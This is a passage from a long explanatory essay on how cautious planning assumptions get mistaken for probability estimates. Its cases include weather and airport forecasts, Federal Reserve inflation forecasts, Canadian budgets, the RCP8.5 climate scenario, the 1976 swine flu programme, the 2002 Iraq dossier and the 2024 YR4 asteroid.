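The Weather Channel also avoided forecasts of 50%, because it believed viewers would think the forecaster had no idea. But a 50% chance of rain is quite a strong forecast, since it is more than twice the usual frequency. Avoiding it made the forecasts worse without making anyone safer.

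### One forecast for two flights

Airport forecasters often have to give a plain yes or no. Airlines use their forecasts of low cloud and poor visibility to decide how much fuel a plane should carry. For *The Value in Probabilities for Aerodrome Forecasts*, Keith and Mason asked forecasters for three Australian airports to add to each routine forecast the probability, to the nearest 10%, of conditions bad enough to affect the fuel decision.

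Qantas supplied the costs for a flight from Singapore to Melbourne. A false alarm cost $1,390, and failing to forecast bad conditions cost $10,535 more than forecasting them correctly. Under the cost-loss rule, C is $1,390 and L is the sum of the two figures, $11,925, so the threshold is 11.7%. But the Melbourne forecasters were in effect forecasting bad conditions as soon as they thought them about 2% likely, which was roughly how often such conditions occurred there. Keith and Mason attribute this to the forecasters' sense of how serious a missed event would be.

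At a threshold of 2%, forecasting errors cost this flight an average of $231. At 11.7%, they would have cost $128. The forecasters' probabilities were somewhat too high, so an airline that used them as they stood would have acted too readily, but its errors would still have cost only $135. (These are calculations, and no airline flew on them.)

On a short flight from Sydney to Melbourne, the threshold was 0.8%, so the forecasters were not cautious enough for that flight. If both planes were due at the same time, their crews would have planned from the same yes-or-no forecast, which could not have suited both. Forecasters in the same office also differed in how readily they answered "yes", so the amount of fuel on a plane could depend on who was on shift. If forecasters gave a probability instead, each crew could apply its own threshold, as Jeffrey's doctor and vet did.

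### When people resent false alarms

Airlines can do the cost-loss calculation for themselves, but the public often gets a single warning, which people may ignore if earlier warnings came to nothing. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, work out how a forecaster should allow for this. In their version of Aesop's fable, answering the boy's call costs the villagers $60 in lost work, and a wolf would eat $600 worth of sheep. At those prices, the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely. As many as 90% of his alarms might then be false, but the villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

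In the simplest version of the model, the share of people who respond to a warning equals the probability at which the forecaster starts to warn. If warnings go out at 10%, one person in ten responds, and if they go out only at 60%, six in ten do. The forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Let c be the cost-loss ratio C/L, and w the probability at which warnings start. The average cost, as a fraction of L, is then:

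1/2 + wc(1 − w) − w(1 − w²)/2

The first term is the average loss if nobody ever takes precautions, the second is what people spend on precautions, and the third is the loss that the precautions prevent. The total is lowest when w = (2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3))/3. If precautions are very cheap, w is close to 1/√3, or about 58%.

Suppose c is 2%, as it was for the dam. If nobody responds to warnings, the average cost is 50% of L. Warning when the probability reaches 2% reduces it only to 49%, because hardly anyone listens. Waiting until the probability reaches 58% reduces it to 31%. If everyone obeyed every warning, the forecaster could warn at 2% and the average cost would be 2%. The higher threshold is therefore much better for a distrustful public, but most of the cost comes from the distrust.

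British forecasters used a 60% threshold for their early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high under the ordinary cost-loss rule. Roulston and Smith suggest that public impatience might justify it. This is less convincing in their more realistic model, where high probabilities are rare, as they are for severe storms, and people can lose patience quickly or slowly. Raising the threshold helped most when people were only slightly impatient. With a cost-loss ratio of 1%, the best threshold could then be about 30%, and using it could cut costs by more than half. A 60% threshold was best only for a very impatient public, and then it probably saved less than 5%.

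Nobody had good measurements of how quickly people lose patience, though LeClerc and Joslyn's later road-salting experiment suggests that the effect is moderate.

The model changes only the point at which the forecaster issues a warning, so the boy can still think a wolf is 10% likely and keep quiet.

### Good scores and good decisions

Even forecasters who add no margin can mislead some of their users. *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared two forecasting systems for Europe in 2021. One, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, uses the physics of the atmosphere. The other, ArchesWeatherGen, is an AI system that learned from past weather. Each produced 50 possible versions of the coming weather, which a user can turn into probabilities.

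The researchers simulated users who had to protect crops from frost, protect people from heat or promise wind power to the electricity grid. They compared the cost each user should have expected from the forecast with the actual cost. Suppose a grower leaves plants uncovered on 100 nights, each with a 10% forecast chance of a frost that would do $1,000 of damage. The grower should expect to lose $10,000. If frost comes on 15 of those nights, the loss is $15,000, so the forecasts understated the loss by $5,000.

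The two systems scored about equally well on standard measures for temperature. In the frost task, ArchesWeatherGen gave better estimates of the cost for plants that die only in severe cold, but this advantage shrank or disappeared for more delicate plants. For wind power a day ahead, it did slightly worse on a standard score but led to slightly lower costs. The researchers made up the cost rules and checked the two systems against different weather records, so this evidence isn't enough for a grower to choose between them.

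In theory, forecasts that gave the right probability for every possible outcome in every situation would lead to the best decisions for all users. But researchers check forecasts on average over many situations, and an average can hide errors near the probability at which a particular user would act. The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts, for example, would have served someone who acts at 60% well, but not someone who acts at 10%.

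### Inflation

Central banks have to act on forecasts too, because a change in interest rates affects prices only after a delay. Staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, prepare inflation forecasts before each meeting of the committee that sets rates, and the bank publishes them about five years later.

Capistrán (2008), in *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts*, found that the Federal Reserve's forecasts seem to have been systematically too low from late 1968 until Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, and too high from then until 1998. Some earlier researchers had judged the forecasts unbiased because the errors from the two periods roughly cancelled out. An earlier version of the paper, Capistrán Carmona (2005), puts the later bias at about half a percentage point, so a forecast of 3% would on average have been followed by inflation of about 2.5%.

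Leaning upwards would be irrational if errors in both directions did equal harm, because the staff could have improved their forecasts just by subtracting half a point. But if underestimating inflation did more harm than overestimating it, the staff might have leaned upwards for the reason that Elke Weber gives for the severity effect. Economists can use the forecast errors to calculate how much more harm underestimates would have to do for the forecasts to be rational.

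Suppose the harm from an error is its square multiplied by a weight that can differ between forecasts that are too low and forecasts that are too high. Suppose also that eight of ten forecasts were half a point too high and two were half a point too low. Raising all ten slightly would make eight errors worse and two better, each by the same amount. A forecaster who was already minimising harm could gain nothing from this change, so the two low forecasts must have mattered as much as the eight high ones, which means each low forecast had four times the weight of a high one. In general, the weight on low forecasts divided by the weight on high forecasts equals the total size of the high errors divided by the total size of the low errors.

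Capistrán Carmona estimated that since Volcker's appointment, forecasts that were too low have counted about four times as much as forecasts that were too high. Before that, they seem to have counted only a third as much.

This method gives a ratio for any forecaster who makes errors in both directions, including an incompetent one, so the ratio can't show by itself that the staff were being careful. A further test provides some evidence that they were. If the staff were leaning towards caution on purpose and otherwise using their information well, then after allowing for the lean, past errors and commercial forecasts shouldn't help predict their errors. The test found no clear sign that they did, but it used only a few decades of quarterly figures, so it could have missed a small effect.

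The forecasters may also simply have been slow to learn. Oil shocks and crop failures pushed up prices in the 1970s, and inflation fell sharply in the early 1980s, so slow learners would have forecast too low in the first period and too high in the second. Capistrán Carmona thinks that slow learning can't easily explain why the bias lasted so long and changed direction. The timing gives his view some support, because the bias changed direction when a chairman determined to control inflation took over. But the chairman's policies also helped to bring inflation down, so slow learners would have started to overestimate it at about the same time.

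If the staff were deliberately forecasting too much inflation, a committee member who took their 3% as a best guess and then raised rates a little further to be safe would have counted the danger of inflation twice. Capistrán Carmona points out that anyone who wanted the expected rate of inflation would first have had to remove the bias from the forecast.

### Canada's surpluses

A government can state its safety margin openly. From the mid-1990s, after years of deficits, Canada's federal budgets set aside a contingency reserve and a further sum for "economic prudence" before stating how much money was available. These margins worked like planning assumptions, because a reader who wanted the best estimate could add them back. In March 2005 a witness told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance (2005) that they totalled more than $30 billion over six years.

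Surpluses still exceeded the government's forecasts. The Department of Finance Canada calculated in 2006 that the federal balance had been an average of $5.6 billion a year better than forecast since 1997–98. In September 2004 the government had asked the economist Tim O'Neill to review its forecasting, and it published his study the following June, according to the department's *Minister of Finance Tables Study on Government's Economic and Fiscal Forecasting* (2005).

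O'Neill found that the forecasts contained "implicit prudence", an unacknowledged margin on top of the declared ones. According to the CCPA, a left-leaning Canadian think tank, he traced it to the government's rule against running a deficit in almost any circumstances. Such a strict rule requires a large margin. If the errors in a budget forecast follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $6 billion, a ministry that aims for an exact balance will run a deficit in half of all years. To reduce this to one year in twenty, it has to aim for a surplus of about $10 billion.

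That may be a sensible precaution for a country with a history of deficits. IRPP's *Accountability and Federalism in the Era of Federal Surpluses* describes these cautious budgeting methods as effective in avoiding deficits. But Parliament could have spent a $10 billion margin, returned it to taxpayers or deliberately used it to pay off debt. Members of Parliament can't debate a reserve that officials have hidden in an estimate of tax revenue, as they could if it appeared in the budget.

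According to the IRPP, another Canadian think tank, the unexpected surpluses went to hurried spending, tax cuts and debt repayment, which damaged trust in the whole budget process. As an example, the committee's witness said that in November 2004 the government reported about $29.5 billion available over six years, after setting aside its declared margins, but the February 2005 budget contained $41.8 billion of new measures for the same period.

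Prudence probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. The provinces' combined balances also beat their forecasts, by $4.7 billion a year over the same period. Some provinces may have had hidden margins of their own, but a stronger-than-expected economy would have improved both federal and provincial budgets.

### The highest climate scenario

People can also come to read a scenario as a forecast without anyone adjusting a number. In 2011 researchers published four paths for greenhouse gases up to 2100, so that climate modellers around the world could run the same cases. The highest was RCP8.5, named after the extra 8.5 watts of heating per square metre it would produce by 2100. It assumed a large population, slow technological progress and no climate policy, and it lay near the top of the range in earlier studies. The researchers did not assign probabilities to the four paths.

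Modellers used RCP8.5 heavily, partly because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation in the weather. Since the path assumed no climate policy, many studies labelled it "business as usual". People outside the field naturally took the label to mean that they should expect nearly 5°C of warming by the end of the century.

The climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this reading in *Nature* in 2020. They pointed out that RCP8.5 required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, and they thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming. They still wanted scientists to consider the worst cases, but to label them clearly and say how likely they were, so that planners could weigh them.

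Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the scenario the same year, calculating that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within about 1% of RCP8.5. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the four paths differ little in their early years and the dispute was mostly about coal in the second half of the century. A better defence is that a planner needs a bad case. Warming soils and permafrost might release more carbon than expected, so even a path with lower emissions could lead to severe warming. An engineer designing a sea wall can reasonably use RCP8.5 without believing that emissions will follow it.

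Researchers led by Detlef van Vuuren designed the scenarios for the newest round of climate modelling, and the highest path has lower emissions than RCP8.5. They consider emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 implausible on the evidence of the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policies and recent trends in emissions.

Thousands of studies used RCP8.5, and much of their work can still be useful if we separate the effects of a given amount of warming from the chance of reaching it. The 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, gives many results by level of warming. A town can look up what 4°C of warming would do to its rivers, then consider separately how likely that much warming is.

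### Caution or misjudgement

In a summary for a January 2008 conference, Bickel and Kim gave two explanations for the Weather Channel's wet bias. They wrote that forecasters wanted to shade their forecasts towards wet, and that the company believed its customers preferred this built-in "hedge". They argued that forecasters should publish unadjusted probabilities and leave precautions to the people who use the forecasts.

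In the journal article that December, Bickel and Kim suggested that the bias could be a by-product of the software. Forecasters changed a description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the probability of rain to match. The program seems to have treated all probabilities below 30% as "dry" and therefore as nearly the same. Either this or the first explanation, that the bias is a precaution, could account for why it rained after only 5.5% of the 20% forecasts, and both could be true.

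More forecasts would measure the 5.5% more precisely, but they would not show whether the forecasters believed 5% and published 20%, or believed 20% and were wrong. More forecasts from the Federal Reserve's staff would likewise not show whether they feared inflation or misunderstood it. O'Neill could better judge the Canadian budgets because he could examine how officials made their forecasts as well as how the forecasts turned out.

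A separate record of what the forecasters thought helps most in telling caution from overestimated risk. In the Australian airport study, forecasters wrote down probabilities as well as issuing their usual forecasts. The Melbourne forecasters forecast "yes" for events that they themselves considered very unlikely, which is caution. But the probabilities they wrote down were also too high, and the study does not show whether they had added a margin there too or overestimated the risk.

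## Swine flu in 1976 and Iraqi weapons in 2002

If officials never write down how likely they think a hazard is, or if the figure never reaches the public, a planning assumption may be the only statement people can find, and they then treat it as the estimate. This happened in the United States in 1976, when the government set out to vaccinate everyone against a flu pandemic that never came. Something similar happened in Britain in 2002, when the government published its case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

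### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, fell ill. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The state's chief epidemiologist bet the senior army doctor that the camp had a flu epidemic, and the doctor sent samples to the state laboratory to prove him wrong. Most of the viruses were that year's ordinary strain, Victoria. But the Center for Disease Control (CDC), a federal agency, found swine flu in four cases, including the man who died.

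The following year, a new health secretary asked a political scientist and a doctor to review what the government had done next. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), drew on official files and interviews. The experts had good reason to worry, because they believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and hardly anyone under 50 was likely to be immune. New strains had also caused pandemics in 1957 and 1968. According to a later government review, *Lessons Learned from 1976 Swine Influenza Program*, experience with only a few strains had led scientists to think that a new strain inevitably brought a pandemic.

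There were also reasons to doubt that a pandemic was coming. Blood tests suggested that the virus had infected as many as 500 recruits, but only 13 were known to have fallen ill. By March, doctors had found no swine flu spreading between people anywhere else in the world.

The CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. One of them, the virologist Edwin Kilbourne, thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the others seem to have put the chance between 2% and 20%, but none argued for a figure at the meeting, because they regarded their estimates as personal judgements and not scientific facts. They agreed that a pandemic was possible and that manufacturers should make a vaccine.

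### From "possible" to "will"

Three days later David Sencer, the CDC's director, finished a memo recommending that the government buy enough vaccine for the whole population, at a total cost of $134 million. Under the heading "Assumptions", he wrote that there was "a strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the next winter. The memo reached President Gerald Ford attached to a briefing from his budget director. In that briefing, *Swine Influenza Program Meeting*, Lynn (1976) told Ford that the health department's epidemiologists called the probability "unknown". Ford could not have learned from either description that most of the advisers thought a pandemic unlikely.

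David Mathews, the health secretary, had asked for the probability a week earlier and received the same answer. That day he wrote to the budget director that there was evidence a major flu epidemic would come that autumn, and that it was projected to kill a million Americans. He had moved from "possible" to "will" and had also assumed that the new flu would be as deadly as the one in 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that some of the advisers may have given separate odds to an epidemic and to its being that deadly. If each had a 2% chance, the chance of both would be 1 in 2,500.

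Sencer later blamed Mathews's office for the comparison with 1918. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), he and Donald Millar, who had managed the programme at the CDC, recalled that the CDC had deliberately played the comparison down. But the second item Sencer listed under "Facts" in his memo was that a related virus had killed 450,000 Americans in 1918 and 1919. He did not predict another pandemic as deadly, but he left his readers to imagine one. They probably took "strong possibility" to mean a higher probability as a result, since people tend to read vague phrases that way when the outcome is more frightening, as they did with skin cancer in Weber and Hilton's experiment.

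### Why nobody gave a number

The officials left out the number on purpose. Theodore Cooper, the department's most senior doctor, refused to give the president one, although he once offered "one to 99". He and Sencer were proud of refusing, according to *Reflections*, the final chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's book. Many of the scientists thought it unprofessional to put a figure on a judgement they couldn't support with laboratory evidence, especially in front of laymen, who might misunderstand it. But laymen also misunderstood "strong possibility", and there was no figure anyone could use to correct them.

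The number may also have seemed unnecessary. Reuel Stallones, one of the advisers, explained the reasoning at the March meeting with a table of four cells, which looks roughly like this:

| | Pandemic | No pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate everyone | Public health protected | Public health unharmed |
| Do nothing | Avoidable deaths | Public health unharmed |

In this table, vaccinating is better if a pandemic comes and no worse if it doesn't, so anyone who accepts the table should vaccinate whatever the probability of a pandemic, as long as it is above zero. Mathews reasoned in much the same way. He took "unknown" to mean more than zero, and thought that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that he had done nothing because the chance was only 2% or 5%.

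In cost-loss terms, the table sets the cost of protecting at zero. Sencer did allow for wasted money, writing that the administration could tolerate unnecessary spending better than "unnecessary death and illness". That is true if the two are equally likely, but if the chance of a pandemic was 10%, waste was nine times as likely as a pandemic. Vaccines can also have side effects, and a vaccination campaign takes staff away from other work. In December 1976 a CDC official reported a rise in measles cases and blamed the swine flu programme for it.

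A better table was possible at the time. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) asked experts, including some of the CDC's advisers, for anonymous estimates. The researchers then weighed the costs and benefits of vaccination, using a 10% probability of an epidemic. They estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion without preventive action, and that buying and giving the vaccine would cost about $1 per person in the target group.

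Suppose that the government offered the vaccine to all 213 million Americans, that half accepted it, and that it protected 70% of those who did. It would prevent 35% of the loss, or $2.1 billion, at a cost of $213 million, so the action threshold is about 10%. Someone who put the chance of an epidemic at 20% should have supported the programme, and someone who put it at 2% should have opposed it, unless they valued the lives at stake much more highly. The advisers' private estimates fell on both sides of the threshold, so disclosing them could have changed the decision.

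Schoenbaum and colleagues concluded that offering the vaccine to everyone would not bring the greatest net benefit. A programme for people aged 25 and over would be worth its cost if more than 59% of that group accepted. The paper was published on 30 September, the day before vaccinations began.

### Two decisions with one deadline

Sencer described the choice as "go or no go" and said it had to be made at once. He was right about manufacturing. Drug companies grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished making the year's supply. The roosters were about to be slaughtered, as they were every year, and without them the companies could not have resumed production for several months.

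The government could have ordered the vaccine and decided later whether to inject it. Sencer combined the two decisions, and the White House agreed. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, later recalled thinking, "So why decide twice?" The president had plenty of other decisions to make, and postponing one might have made him look indecisive. That worry was reasonable, but it concerned the president's image rather than the risk from the flu.

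Ford did ask for other opinions. On 24 March he gathered scientists at the White House, including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines, and asked for a show of hands on whether to go ahead. Everyone raised a hand. He asked for objections and nobody spoke, so he offered to hear any doubts in private. One of the experts later regretted not saying that the country should wait until it was sure the threat was real.

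A show of hands on what to do reveals little about how likely the hazard is. An expert who thought a pandemic 30% likely but mild and one who thought it 3% likely but deadly could both have voted yes. Ford announced the programme that afternoon. He said that nobody knew how serious the threat was, but that the country "cannot afford to take a chance". Nobody had pointed out to him that vaccinating 200 million people was also taking a chance.

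### Alexander's question

One adviser had wanted to separate the two decisions. Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, believed that doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into people's bodies, especially those of 200 million people. At the March meeting he asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, depending on how the preparations and the disease were progressing. Harold Schmeck, a *New York Times* reporter who was there, remembered Alexander asking this seriously and getting no answer. Alexander was a mild man, some of the others barely recalled him raising the question, and he was not invited to the White House.

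Neustadt and Fineberg turn his question into a general one for advisers: "Which evidence would make us alter course to what?" They think this question is the best substitute when experts refuse to give a probability. An adviser who won't say "10%" may still be willing to say, "If we see no more cases by September, we should store the vaccine," and officials can later check whether more cases appeared.

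They suggest that Sencer could have recommended making the vaccine and preparing to use it, with a second outbreak of a given size as the trigger (in the sense used earlier) for mass vaccination. Because vaccination would have started automatically, Sencer would not have needed to win a second argument with a hostile budget office or a White House in the middle of an election campaign.

The CDC had a serious objection to storing the vaccine. Its staff thought that a pandemic strain, helped by air travel, could spread across the country in less than two months. They expected a vaccination campaign to take two or three months, and each person would need another two weeks to become immune. An official in another agency imagined how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. But one state health commissioner said that in a real emergency he could have vaccinated everyone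 willing within six weeks. Sabin, who by June also wanted to store the vaccine, proposed training volunteers who could vaccinate a whole area in a day or two.

Later events give the CDC some support. In its busiest week, the programme vaccinated 6.4 million people, and at that speed it would have taken about four months to reach half the population. But nobody was dying of swine flu at the time. Many more people would probably have volunteered and queued during a real outbreak, so it is hard to guess how fast vaccination would have gone.

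By the figures in the earlier calculation, giving the vaccine would cost about another $107 million once the government had bought it. Suppose that waiting for a second outbreak would lose half the benefit of vaccination, or about $1 billion, if a pandemic came. At a 10% chance of a pandemic, waiting has an expected loss of about $105 million and saves an average of $96 million, so vaccinating at once is slightly better. At 5%, the expected loss is only about $53 million and the average saving is about $101 million, so waiting is much better. If waiting would lose the whole benefit, as the CDC feared, vaccinating at once would still be very slightly better at 5%. The choice was therefore close, and it depended on how the probability had changed since March.

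### A probability that could not fall

By July the probability of a pandemic had very likely fallen. Nobody had found another outbreak, even in the southern hemisphere, where it was winter. Suppose a virus that was going to cause a pandemic had a 50% chance of causing a noticeable outbreak by July. An adviser who had started with a 10% probability of a pandemic should then have lowered it to about 5%. Trials had also shown that a single dose did not work well in children, who had been the main spreaders of flu in earlier pandemics. This reduced the programme's benefit regardless of how likely a pandemic was.

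Ford met Mathews and Cooper on 19 July and asked whether their assumptions about the disease had changed since March. Cooper said they had not, because a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists thought a pandemic was becoming less likely every week, but, as Neustadt and Fineberg put it, "there can be no fall-off from 'unknown'". Ford concluded that the programme had to continue. By contrast, astronomers published a probability that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth, so everyone could see it change.

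Insurers had meanwhile refused to cover the manufacturers, who would not bottle the vaccine without insurance. Congress was slow to help until a deadly illness struck people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania. For a few days, swine flu seemed a possible cause. Tests had ruled it out by 5 August, but within a week Congress passed a law making the federal government responsible for claims. Neustadt and Fineberg think the scare made the difference, because members could now imagine television coverage of an outbreak.

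### What the programme did

Vaccinations began on 1 October and ended on 16 December. More than 40 million people had a swine flu injection, twice as many as had ever been vaccinated against flu in one season. The pandemic did not come, and most of the few cases doctors found that winter were in people who had caught the virus from pigs.

The programme stopped because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis. Early figures suggested that vaccinated people were about eleven times as likely to develop it. Their risk was still only about 1 in 105,000, and their risk of dying from it about 1 in 2 million. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would lead to about 380 cases and 20 deaths. These cases and deaths belong in the top right cell of Stallones's table, where he had put no harm.

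Sencer and Millar defended the programme thirty years later. They argued that it is better to do too much than too little when people might die, and that the benefits of vaccination would have far outweighed the risk of Guillain-Barré if the virus had spread. They compared the direct cost of $137 million with the "inestimable but astronomical" cost of a pandemic. This is a good argument for a low threshold, but it leaves out the probability of a pandemic, so it would also support vaccinating everyone against any new virus that might spread. They conceded that the decision to start vaccinating on the evidence of Fort Dix alone deserved serious question and debate.

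The absence of a pandemic doesn't prove the experts wrong. If the chance was 10%, the experts who said 10% were right, even though there would be no pandemic nine times out of ten. Hindsight could also have affected the estimates of 2% to 20% that Neustadt and Fineberg's interviewees gave, because by then the programme had become an embarrassment and it was tempting to remember having had doubts. The anonymous estimates are better evidence because the experts gave them in 1976, before anyone knew what would happen. The 10% that Schoenbaum and colleagues used falls within the range that the advisers remembered.

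Other governments did less. Canada's health ministry recommended vaccinating about half the population, and the World Health Organization recommended waiting to see what happened. This doesn't show that their experts saw the risk more clearly. Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best*, found that the WHO recommended waiting because its member states could produce only limited amounts of vaccine. A country that can't make a vaccine has to wait whether the chance of a pandemic is 2% or 50%, so inaction can be as poor a guide to what people believe as action. Since no pandemic came, nobody knows which plan would have worked best in one.

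### The one percent doctrine

Lynn's list of people attending a White House meeting on swine flu in March 1976 includes Richard Cheney, then Ford's chief of staff. By 2001 Cheney was vice-president. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind describes his reaction, two months after the attacks of 11 September, to reports that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met leaders of al-Qaeda. According to Suskind, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty in its response. Suskind argues that this idea shaped American policy for years, including towards Iraq. (The swine flu meeting may have had nothing to do with it.)

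Part of the doctrine is sound. A nuclear explosion in a city might kill 100,000 people, so even a 1% chance of one is more than enough to justify questioning the scientists, watching their bank accounts and searching cargo. Waiting until the evidence made a bomb more likely than not would be the second mistake described at the start, ignoring a hazard because it is improbable. In Suskind's account, Cheney was also talking about how to respond, and did not claim that the scientists were certainly helping al-Qaeda.

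But treating a 1% chance as a certainty ignores the harm done by the response. Suppose the explosion would kill 100,000 people and a war to prevent it would kill 20,000. If the explosion were certain, the war would save 80,000 lives. At a 1% chance, the war would kill 20,000 people to prevent an average of 1,000 deaths. The war would save lives on average only if the chance of an explosion were above 20%.

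The doctrine also leads to contradictory advice, because responses have risks of their own. An invasion might have a 1% chance of scattering a country's weapons among terrorists. If the government must treat that as a certainty too, it must both invade and not invade. It can resolve the contradiction only by comparing the probabilities and the losses, which the doctrine was supposed to make unnecessary.

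### The British dossier

In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. After the invasion in March 2003, searchers found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and the government appointed a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, to examine the intelligence. The committee reported in July 2004.

Before the dossier, ministers received assessments from the Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of senior officials and heads of the intelligence agencies. These included warnings about the intelligence on Iraq's weapons, which the committee described in March 2002 as "sporadic and patchy". But in a foreword to the dossier, the prime minister, Tony Blair, wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

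Butler's committee thought it a serious weakness that the dossier left out the warnings. RFE/RL (2004) quotes its conclusion that readers may have got the impression of "fuller and firmer intelligence" than there was. PBS (2004) quotes its view that Blair may have strengthened that impression by calling the dossier's contents "extensive, detailed and authoritative" in the House of Commons. The committee also thought the dossier's best-known claim, that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order, was unclear and should not have appeared in that form.

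The committee also explained how the assessments had gone wrong. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Western intelligence had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme, and analysts were anxious not to repeat the mistake. The committee wrote that this created a risk of "worst case estimates, shorn of their caveats" becoming the prevailing wisdom.

One figure in the dossier shows how easily a worst case can be mistaken for a fact. When United Nations inspectors left Iraq in 1998, they could not account for up to 360 tonnes of chemical agent, which Iraq might have hidden or might have destroyed without keeping proper records. The full 360 tonnes was a sensible worst case, but dropping the caveat turns "Iraq may have 360 tonnes" into "Iraq has 360 tonnes". The American-led team that searched the country after the invasion concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons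 in 1991.

A general preparing an invasion could reasonably plan for all 360 tonnes. Protective suits cost little compared with the lives they might save, so they are worth issuing even if a chemical attack is very unlikely, and coalition troops did carry them into Iraq. Starting a war requires much greater confidence that the weapons exist, because the war itself will kill many people. A figure chosen to protect soldiers was far too pessimistic an estimate for deciding whether to invade.

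Butler's committee did not think that politicians had deliberately distorted the intelligence. According to the Acronym Institute's summary of the committee's findings, any blame was collective, and the government had relied too much on Iraqi dissidents and later had to withdraw key claims that came from unreliable agents. Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, shows that Blair accepted the committee's conclusions in full. Worst cases could have lost their caveats as they passed from one group to another without anyone lying, just as "possible" could have become "will" in 1976.

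The government also had a chance to ask Alexander's question. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found very little over the next few months. Butler's committee was surprised that neither ministers nor the intelligence agencies had reassessed the intelligence as these results came in. Iraq had hidden weapons before, so a failed search was only weak evidence that it had none. But a well-informed search that finds nothing should lower the estimated probability of weapons a little, and many such searches should lower it a lot. Anyone who attributes every failed search to good hiding has an estimate that can't fall, as Ford did with "unknown".

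Most experts in 1976 privately thought a pandemic was unlikely, whereas in 2002 many analysts, including some in countries that opposed the war, believed that Iraq probably had some chemical or biological weapons. Restoring the caveats would have made the dossier more honest and its readers less confident, but most readers would probably still have concluded that Iraq had weapons. The planning assumption had influenced the analysts' estimates as well as replacing them in public statements.

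### Two failures chosen because they failed

These cases are not a random sample. They are well known, and led to official inquiries, because the feared threat did not materialize. If swine flu had spread in 1976, people might remember Sencer as the man who saved a million lives, and few would care that he had refused to give a number. So the cases can't show how often planning assumptions replace estimates, or whether governments that plan for the worst usually do better than those that don't.

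We also can't tell from these cases what a better estimate would have changed. Mathews thought that even a 2% chance was enough to act on, so he would probably have backed the programme in March even if Cooper had given him a figure. A figure would have been more likely to matter in July, when Ford asked whether anything had changed. Britain might have gone to war even with every caveat in place, since Blair had other reasons for supporting the United States.

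The documents are much better evidence about how an estimate loses its uncertainty. Anyone can compare Mathews's letter and the dossier's foreword with what the experts had told ministers and see that the wording became more certain. To learn how common this is, researchers would need to choose their cases before knowing the outcomes. They could, for example, take every scenario in one year's national risk register and, several years later, ask the officials responsible how likely they now thought each scenario was and what had changed their minds.

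## Finding out whether the hazard was real

Swine flu did not spread in 1976 even in countries that waited instead of vaccinating, so the American vaccine can't be the reason there was no pandemic. Astronomers can watch an asteroid without moving it, and in 2025 they settled within weeks whether the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth. People who take precautions don't always get such a clear answer. The programmers who searched for the Y2K bug in the 1990s and fixed it also removed much of the evidence of what it would have done. Companies that make AI models have added safeguards while still trying to find out whether their models are dangerous enough to need them.

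### An asteroid on a possible collision course

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4, two days after it had passed the Earth. It orbits the Sun about once every four years, and a few of its possible paths led to a collision with the Earth on 22 December 2032. Astronomers estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city.

Governments and space agencies had agreed beforehand what to do at given probabilities. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide group of observers set up on the United Nations' recommendation, issues a warning when an object more than about 10 metres wide has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. A related group of space agencies considers planning a mission when the object is over 50 metres wide and the impact would come within 50 years.

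*Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reviews for NASA how this worked in practice. On 27 January three centres that calculate orbits, one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency (ESA) and one in Italy, agreed that the probability of impact had passed 1%. Two days later IAWN sent the United Nations its first such warning outside an exercise. NASA's figure reached 3.1% on 18 February. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, this was the highest the agency had recorded for an object of that size or larger. New observations cut it to 1.5% the next day and 0.28% the day after. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), dated 24 February, gave it as 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000.

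The estimated chance of an asteroid impact usually rises and then collapses, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). Early observations leave a long, thin strip of places where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact. Suppose the strip is 1.3 million km long and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along it. The Earth is about 13,000 km wide, so if the Earth lies in the strip, the chance of a hit is 1%. Better observations shorten the strip. If it shrinks to 430,000 km with the Earth still inside, the chance rises to 3%, although the asteroid's path hasn't changed. When the strip shrinks again and leaves the Earth outside, the chance falls to zero.

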